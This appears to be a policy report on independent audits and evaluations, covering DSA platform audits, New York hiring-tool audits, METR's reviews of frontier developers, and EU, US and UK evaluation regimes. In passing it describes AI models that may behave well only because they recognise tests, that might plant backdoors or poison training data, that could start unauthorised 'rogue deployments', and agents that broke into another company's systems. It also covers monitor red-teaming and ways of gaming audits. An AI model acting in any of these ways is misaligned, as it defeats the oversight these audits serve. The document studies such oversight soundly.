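The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to commission an independent audit every year, covering duties that range from explaining why a post was removed to limiting "systemic risks" such as harm to public debate. In August 2026 the European Commission extended these rules to Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine, so an AI developer will also have to commission these audits (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

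The auditors must follow a delegated regulation, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law. They must reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use, and break down the risk of a wrong conclusion as accountants do. For each duty they conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform must publish a response.

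Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of reports, published in late 2025 and covering 23 services, with those from the year before. KPMG competes in the field it was judging, but its counts come from public documents. In the second round, 79% of the conclusions on individual duties were positive (up from 72%), 15% were positive with comments (down from 17%) and 6% were negative (down from 11%).

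The auditors most often found violations of the duty to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. On this duty, 43% of the audits were negative. Several platforms had been late to publish summaries of their terms or had not translated the terms into every EU language. Auditors can check duties like these by reading documents or comparing dates.

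The audits delivered much less on systemic risk, where the law is vague. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first 19 reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had the right paperwork. For example, platforms must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a "critical impact" before launching it. In at least three audits, the auditor recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do these assessments but did not say that any particular launch should have had one, because that would have meant deciding what counts as critical. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some of the compliance benchmarks came from the platforms.

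The auditors' caution is understandable, since nobody had settled what a good assessment of systemic risk looks like, and a firm that invented its own standard could have contradicted the Commission. The remedy is for the regulator to supply the standard. In July 2025 the Commission published detailed guidelines on protecting children online, which auditors can use as a benchmark, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact.

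### X changes its auditor

The consultancy FTI audited X, formerly Twitter, in the first round and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. The Commission was investigating X over the same duties at the time. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never gave FTI the assessment. FTI declined to say whether X had kept the required records because it could not verify that they existed.

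X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating, and it followed this advice. BDO's report came out in late November 2025 and, by KPMG's count, contained no negative conclusion on any individual duty. On December 5 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, after an investigation that began in 2023.

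BDO had not vouched for X on the matters it left open, and the industry group's argument for its advice is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. But any auditor can lack evidence that someone else holds, and auditors usually handle this by stating what evidence their conclusion rests on. Under the group's advice, auditors tell the overseer least about the duties most in doubt. Changing auditors is legitimate, and some EU rules on other audits require it, but Albert adds that a platform can replace a critical auditor with one it expects to stay silent. This resembles the rating shopping that economists have modelled, except that FTI's report remains public.

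### Passing an audit without complying

An auditee can get a good result by narrowing the scope of the audit. A New York employer can decide that the law does not cover its tool, and a platform can write the benchmark for auditing its own compliance. Auditors also narrow the scope for ordinary reasons. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* advises them to tailor their criteria to each AI system, and accepts that an audit may not cover every risk. So an overseer needs to know who chose the criteria and what they left out.

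The auditee can also choose the data. Suppose a hiring tool's true impact ratio for women is 0.75, and each month it screens 100 men and 100 women, advancing about half the men. In any given month, the ratio has roughly a 35% probability of being 0.8 or higher by chance. An employer that can look at four months and submit the best one has about an 82% chance of finding at least one month that reaches 0.8. Every record would be genuine, so the auditor would find nothing wrong with the data submitted. The overseer can prevent this by fixing the period in advance. New York's practice is looser. Some employers' 2024 audits appeared to reuse the period from 2023, while others used newer data or a mixture of old and new.

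Finally, a system can behave differently during an audit than in normal use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road.

Whether an auditor can detect this kind of manipulation depends largely on whether the company can predict which applications are tests. If it can, it can answer them exactly as a law-abiding company would, and no analysis of the answers can distinguish the two companies, however many applications the auditor sends. If the test applications look like everyone else's, the company has to treat them alike, and ordinary sampling works. For example, if the tool mistreats 5% of applicants in a way the auditor would recognise, 59 random test applications have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

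An auditor can detect falsified records if copies exist elsewhere. If an employer has altered 10% of the decisions in its file, checking 30 random entries against the letters applicants received would expose at least one alteration about 96% of the time. Omitted records are harder to catch. The limits Gerchick and colleagues calculated depend on x, the number of missing people. An auditor who gets that number from the auditee, or doesn't get it at all, cannot say how wrong the published ratio might be.

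An auditor can learn more from carefully chosen questions than from random ones if the system is simple. When a tool adds up ten weighted scores, ten well-chosen answers reveal all the weights, and a false eleventh answer would contradict them. Large neural networks can produce almost any pattern of answers, so the auditor can infer little about some applicants from the answers for others. If a system could produce any pattern at all, no choice of questions would beat a random sample for estimating a measure such as the impact ratio.

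None of these methods helps if the company changes its tool after the audit. An overseer would need a record of which version the auditor tested, and the New York law doesn't require one.

### A prototype assurance report

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a standard process that examines how an organisation built an AI system as well as how well the system works. The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then rates each stage of the work, from the initial idea to monitoring after release, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The ratings lead to one of four grades for the whole system:

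1. The assessor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The lowest grade is the most useful addition for an overseer. When an auditee withholds its files, the lack of access becomes the report's main finding, so the auditee cannot get a clean report with a caveat in an appendix.

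The team tried the process on two real systems. One labelled business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The team interviewed four people at the firm and seven at the agency. They learned that the firm had built its tool partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. At the agency, a future user said there was no way to find out how the system affected the people it was for. A New York-style bias audit would have detected neither problem.

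Six experts in auditing and governance also heard a ten-minute presentation of the process and mostly thought it sound. One considered it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for it. These are early tests, and the research team ran both trials itself. It collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so it tested the interviews but not the half of the process that measures outcomes. The accounting firm PwC, which could gain from a market in such reports, partly funded the research.

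### Between the auditor and the overseer

Much of the information loss in European audits happens when someone condenses the auditors' long reports. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received negative overall opinions. Wikipedia received one with negative conclusions on 23% of its duties, and so did other services with negative conclusions on only a few per cent. X received one with no negative conclusions, because its auditor took into account the open investigations into the platform. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position to X, but their auditor gave no overall opinion. An official who read only the overall opinions could not have ranked these platforms or explained why they differed.

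The figures for individual duties are more informative but still not uniform. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times. The summary table in the published version of the Google Play report (Google, 2025) combines "positive" and "positive with comments" as "in compliance". Auditors also described their testing inconsistently. When a reader doesn't know whether the auditor inspected a policy or tried the feature, "positive" could mean either that the feature works or that the platform has a policy about it.

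An audit report may not be formally addressed to the overseer. BDO (2025) addressed its report on X to the company's directors. The public can read it, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the third-round documents, published at the end of 2026, as lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a tool that lets AI assistants search the reports and cite the page for each answer. This adds another intermediary, but readers can check its answers against the original reports.

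In New York, the published audits omit far more. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, and in 62% they could not find the type of job. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. The researchers recommend a central register, permanent copies and a version number for each tool. These changes would cost little and let outsiders check much more, but they would not have been enough for the city's own reviewers, who had 32 companies' audits and reported one problem.

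## What do outside evaluators of frontier models see, and what may they pass on?

Frontier AI developers have mostly admitted outside evaluators by choice, whereas New York's employers and Europe's largest platforms have to hire auditors. Frontier developers can therefore negotiate what an evaluator sees and how much of it the evaluator may publish. METR's work between October 2025 and November 2026 shows how these terms operate, because METR published many of them along with its findings.

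Developers do not pay METR in cash for these engagements, but they give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they sell model use. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

| Engagement | What METR had to work with | Overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample test data, written answers, interviews | Agreed that the risk was low |
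| Review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report and other internal material | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| Review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, May 2026 | The report and an unpublished supplement | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| Report on four developers, covering February and March 2026 | The companies' strongest internal models and unpublished information about how they used them | AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but not highly robust ones |
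| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of its risk report | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Internal data, about 15 interviews, private version of the risk report | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before |

### The same verdict for different reasons

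In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a backdoor in code or poison its successors' training data. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full report, the version it planned to publish, and a critique by its own stress-testing team. METR sent a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and Anthropic responded, but METR could not publish the responses. METR then asked for more detail on several points, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

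Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had weighed them fairly against the public's interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one in the text. METR found them justified and identified the ones that mattered to its assessment, which removed an estimate of how far Anthropic had scaled up computing for Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. Readers therefore had to trust METR that the conclusion also held for Opus 4.1, but they knew what kind of evidence had been withheld.

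An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues with Anthropic's argument, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. The revision is good for safety, but it makes the developer's reasoning look better than it was before someone else corrected it. In March and May 2026, METR addressed this by publishing two reviews each time, one of the original report and one of Anthropic's revision. It advised readers to use the review of the original.

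The March review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR worried that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it could tell they were tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It still agreed that the risk was very low, and said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

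In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

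METR could make these criticisms because it had seen more than the public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had supplied the list of survey questions, details of how it followed up with participants, and five passages it cut from the public report.

The review of October 20, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, again agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave METR a less favourable view of the company's monitoring than the public evidence would have. A reader who assumed the omitted evidence was neutral would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

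The case for safety weakened over these reviews, but a minister who heard only the verdicts might not have realized it, because all four were "low" or "very low". In October 2025 METR found Anthropic's own evidence mostly sufficient. By May 2026 it was relying on evidence from elsewhere, and by that October on what the models could not do. Neither can be relied on for long, because a model that Anthropic keeps for internal use has no public record of safe operation, and limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence with each new generation.

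### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to the model's unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it withstand strong countermeasures.

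Some earlier contracts required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval. In this project, the companies could decide which of their unpublished facts METR disclosed but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor changes, for accuracy or to add information.

However, until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave without anyone outside being told. This could bias the results even if METR reported honestly. Suppose six companies joined a study like this one, and the two with the worst findings left. The report would be accurate about the other four, but a regulator that took them as typical of the industry would be too confident. Companies shopping around for ratings has the same effect. The regulator also couldn't conclude anything from the missing companies'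 silence, because it wouldn't know that they had taken part.

The companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished details about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note to the reader.

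METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and said that this had influenced both the silent exit option and how rarely it contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. The report would therefore have been little help to a regulator deciding which of the four to inspect first.

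METR stood by its conclusions and called the project an excellent step towards a repeatable method. It also said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments needed clearer standards for what companies must disclose. Some of the four companies might not have taken part under stricter terms. The compromise was reasonable for a pilot but would be a poor basis for regulation.

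METR has also sent people into companies for narrower jobs. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in which staff tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company. One was at Anthropic, and the other was at OpenAI and included an employee of Redwood Research. The testers found vulnerabilities in both exercises.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR examined whether AI was already speeding up the development of better AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, or about 28 person-weeks, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

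METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. It could also ask Anthropic's researchers to explain the numbers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself. The access was better than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline any request.

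Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check was meant to cover how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR reported this, so readers at least know that the question is open.

One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

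Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks where someone can say exactly what a good answer looks like. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

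### What reached the reader

Anthropic could redact any unpublished information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR exercised this right at the start of its report, where it told readers that the redacted evidence had often been open to several interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what the evidence meant.

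METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it had seen but could not describe included key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods had become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The main evidence readers could see was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

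Readers could also see some much weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a result, which may not be useful.

METR's final range of 1.3 to 3 is close to what an outsider might have reached from the index alone, so readers cannot tell how far the redacted evidence changed METR's mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the hidden case was stronger than the public one. That may be right, but the hidden case could be stronger because it supports a higher figure or because it supports the same figure more firmly, and these would call for different responses.

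The redactions most limited what readers could learn about future progress. A government deciding whether to slow AI development would want to know whether the acceleration will continue, which depends on whether some bottleneck, such as the time it takes to run experiments, will limit it. Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could tell the public roughly how fast Anthropic had been progressing, but much of what it knew about where the company was heading stayed private.

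The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the company put its central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

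The public wording was consistent with the company's central estimate, so it was not false. But it gave an upper limit, while the private version gave an uncertain number that might be above or below two. Outsiders could not have discovered this difference from the public report alone; they needed someone who had read both versions and had permission to describe it. Anthropic could have redacted the private wording and evidently chose not to, which is to its credit, but the public still learned of the discrepancy only with the company's consent.

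News coverage of the findings left out more detail. AP (2026) reported in a one-sentence summary at the top of its story that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary omitted the range of uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks, as is normal in news. METR had published both qualifications, so secrecy was not the reason that people who read only the summary would have missed them.

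### Can deep access replace publication?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The company also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

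Anthropic says it wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore argues that evaluators should see nearly as much as the company does, and publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. When the November assessment came out, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the withheld details could show other developers how to go faster.

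Secrets can also leak from evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other, someone systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a developer that shares its training methods with several evaluators has to trust the security of each.

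Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had set out a different view before the November assessment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" developers' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. No one has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She would rather evaluators investigated such questions as scientists do, by coming up with hypotheses and ways to test them, and then published as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She calls this evidence transparency.

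Under Cotra's standard, readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying about what it saw. But they should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions, because they could judge the evidence for themselves. Publication would also help developers copy each other's safety methods, since competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share the details privately. And it would let scientists outside the industry help set standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have much less to gain from faster development.

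She also argues that if an evaluator examines a company's models and reports only a general verdict, nobody else can tell whether it did a good job. Publishing the evidence and methods makes it easier to see which evaluators are competent, and harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will never publish everything, because they have limited time and companies have trade secrets. To show how much evaluators can still share, she cites METR's August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its code or the prompts it used for the analysis. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

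The two positions overlap, since Anthropic wants evaluators to share some evidence and Cotra accepts some redactions. They differ mainly over how much a reader should have to take on trust. Evidence about how a company tests or monitors its models can often be published without helping anyone build a stronger one. The November assessment was a harder case for both positions because evidence that AI is speeding up research consists largely of facts about what makes research faster. The details that would let outsiders check METR's estimate might also help a competitor catch up, and publication would spread them along with good safety practice.

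Anthropic's approach works best if the evidence has one obvious meaning. METR could then report what it saw, and readers would need to trust only its honesty. In November, though, METR said that the hidden evidence could mean several things, and its team was not unanimous. Readers therefore had to rely on the kind of judgement that Cotra wants them to be able to check.

One compromise is to publish later. Details of how a company trained its models lose commercial value as competitors catch up, so the company could release them after a year or two. That would be too late for the decision at hand, but other experts could then check whether the evaluator had judged well, which would help overseers decide whether to trust it again. Another option is to show the private evidence to a second reader. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic,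 and said that members should want to see the full report. Like the minister, they would lack the expertise to interpret it unless they brought in their own experts.

### How independent is METR?

Greater access would not help much if the evaluator were unwilling to use it. SE Gyges's newsletter post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a response to Amodei's comparison with banking supervisors, concludes flatly that it is not.

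Gyges's most serious objection is that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and that under the same rules METR would probably have to withdraw.

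Gyges also considers METR's funding entangled. Its free tokens are worth a lot of money, though Gyges does not suspect METR of selling them. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, once funded the organisation METR grew out of. METR later received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

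METR is also small. It has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a few of them work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic has thousands of staff and millions of users. Finally, METR has no legal authority. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its government supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know this.

METR has conceded some of this. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that nobody should regard its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It has also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Funding on that scale makes tokens less important, but the question about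 donors still depends on who gave the money.

Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses cash, which helps it meet the financial condition. Its operational independence is more doubtful, because METR cannot do this kind of work without the company's cooperation and has said that the need for good relationships affected its decisions on the four-company report.

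Whether the objection about staff numbers holds depends on what METR is supposed to do. Two or three people can investigate one well-chosen question in eleven weeks, as they did with the speed of research, but they could not watch a company of thousands for misconduct or search hundreds of millions of transcripts. An overseer should not assume from the phrase "embedded evaluators" that anyone is doing either.

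METR's published record is the best evidence on whether closeness has softened its findings. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in all five reviews of the company's risk reports, counting the companion review in November. Those agreements are informative only if METR would have disagreed about a more dangerous system, which they cannot show. But a captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish that a client's evidence was inadequate, point out a miscounted survey answer, or tell readers that the company had redacted most of what mattered. METR has clearly been willing to embarrass Anthropic over its reasoning, but it has not yet had to show whether it would risk losing its access by saying publicly that a model was too dangerous.

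Gyges is right that METR's only real power is to publish, and that Anthropic can take away the material METR would publish about. But the arrangement is public, so people would notice if Anthropic ended it and ask why, which makes ending it harder than if the company could leave silently. Anthropic could more easily refuse a particular document or drop one question, as it did with the check on computing power. An overseer who wants to rely on embedded evaluators should therefore insist that they can always report such refusals, even when they cannot say what they were refused.

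## What do governments require of the evaluators they rely on?

METR saw what the developers agreed to show it. A government can go further by requiring developers by law to open their files, pressing companies to hire auditors, or employing its own testers. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom combine these methods in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who receives the findings | Can the developer refuse? |
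|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | The Commission | Only at the risk of a fine |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The Commission's AI Office | It need not sign, and the Code has exemptions |
| White House accord | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | Yes |
| US government testing before release | The US government | The US government | Formally, yes |
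| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | The institute, the developer and sometimes the public | Yes |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties if a model could pose a "systemic risk". The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained aren't enough to show whether the provider is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific advisers.

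The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes draft rules under which this access covered the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its API (the interface through which software sends it queries and gets answers). A provider that fails to give access or breaks its other duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

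The final rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the text published by the European Commission, a decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit, and may set minimum standards for speed and capacity. These details can determine whether an evaluation is useful. If a developer's interface handled only 100 questions an hour, the 40,000 tasks in the invented example would take more than two weeks at one question each. Tasks for AI agents usually require many questions, so they would take longer.

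The EU AI Act requires the experts to be independent of every AI provider. The draft rules added criteria for judging their independence and an open selection process, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The Commission also buys technical help, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of AI safety work.

A wider set of amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the amendments strengthened the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems, with powers to inspect premises and accept binding commitments from providers.

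The Commission needs a reason to use Article 92, so it won't routinely evaluate every new model. For routine checks, the EU relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to supplement their own tests with tests by qualified independent evaluators, and to give those evaluators adequate access, time and resources. The provider picks the evaluators and passes any available reports to the AI Office.

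A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. If the search fails, the developer must count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

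Both exemptions are understandable, since testing every minor update would waste scarce evaluators, and qualified evaluators may not be available. But the developer makes the comparison between the two models, and the terms it offers can affect whether its search for evaluators succeeds. An offer of three weeks' work, little access and a strict confidentiality agreement might attract nobody. The AI Office would have to judge from the developer's written justification whether qualified evaluators were unavailable or had turned down bad terms.

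### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems. First an internal team and then an external auditor or evaluator checks that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives all their reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

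The company therefore chooses the auditor, and its own board is the overseer. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, which the auditor confirms is fair. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, provides only for reporting to the board.

Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each also promised to have minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. An auditor may therefore start work a month before its client has to settle the standards for the controls being audited. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes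 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The auditor's task is also unclear. In September it was to assess whether the company's controls work, but the December statement refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". These are different jobs, because an auditor could confirm that a company runs every test in its safety policy without learning whether the tests are any good.

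Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules, partly because they would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors.

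Both writers' firms sell audits, as Desai's article discloses. Accreditation rules would bring such firms business and could shut out small research groups that know more about AI but have never applied for a certificate. The writers' financial interest is a reason to examine the rules they propose, but the accord does leave these questions open.

The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. It covers Meta, which stayed out of the EU's Code, and a board can delay a release the same day it hears bad news. But a board that gets a bad report may have commercial reasons to release the model anyway, and people outside the company might not know about the report.

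The two best-known American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, did not require outside audits when they were signed in 2025. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to what extent they used outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York City's law on hiring tools does require an outside audit, but only for bias.

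### Governments that do their own testing

The UK's AI Security Institute employs its own experts, so the government doesn't have to depend on an auditor the developer chose. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the institute tested more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025. Developers mostly gave it access to query the models, along with limited access to the internals of some. The institute has no legal power to demand this access, so although it doesn't need developers' money, it still needs their cooperation, as METR does.

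The United States has also moved towards government testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) describes them as renegotiated versions of agreements from Joe Biden's presidency. CGTN (2026) links the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company declined to release it publicly. American news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos.

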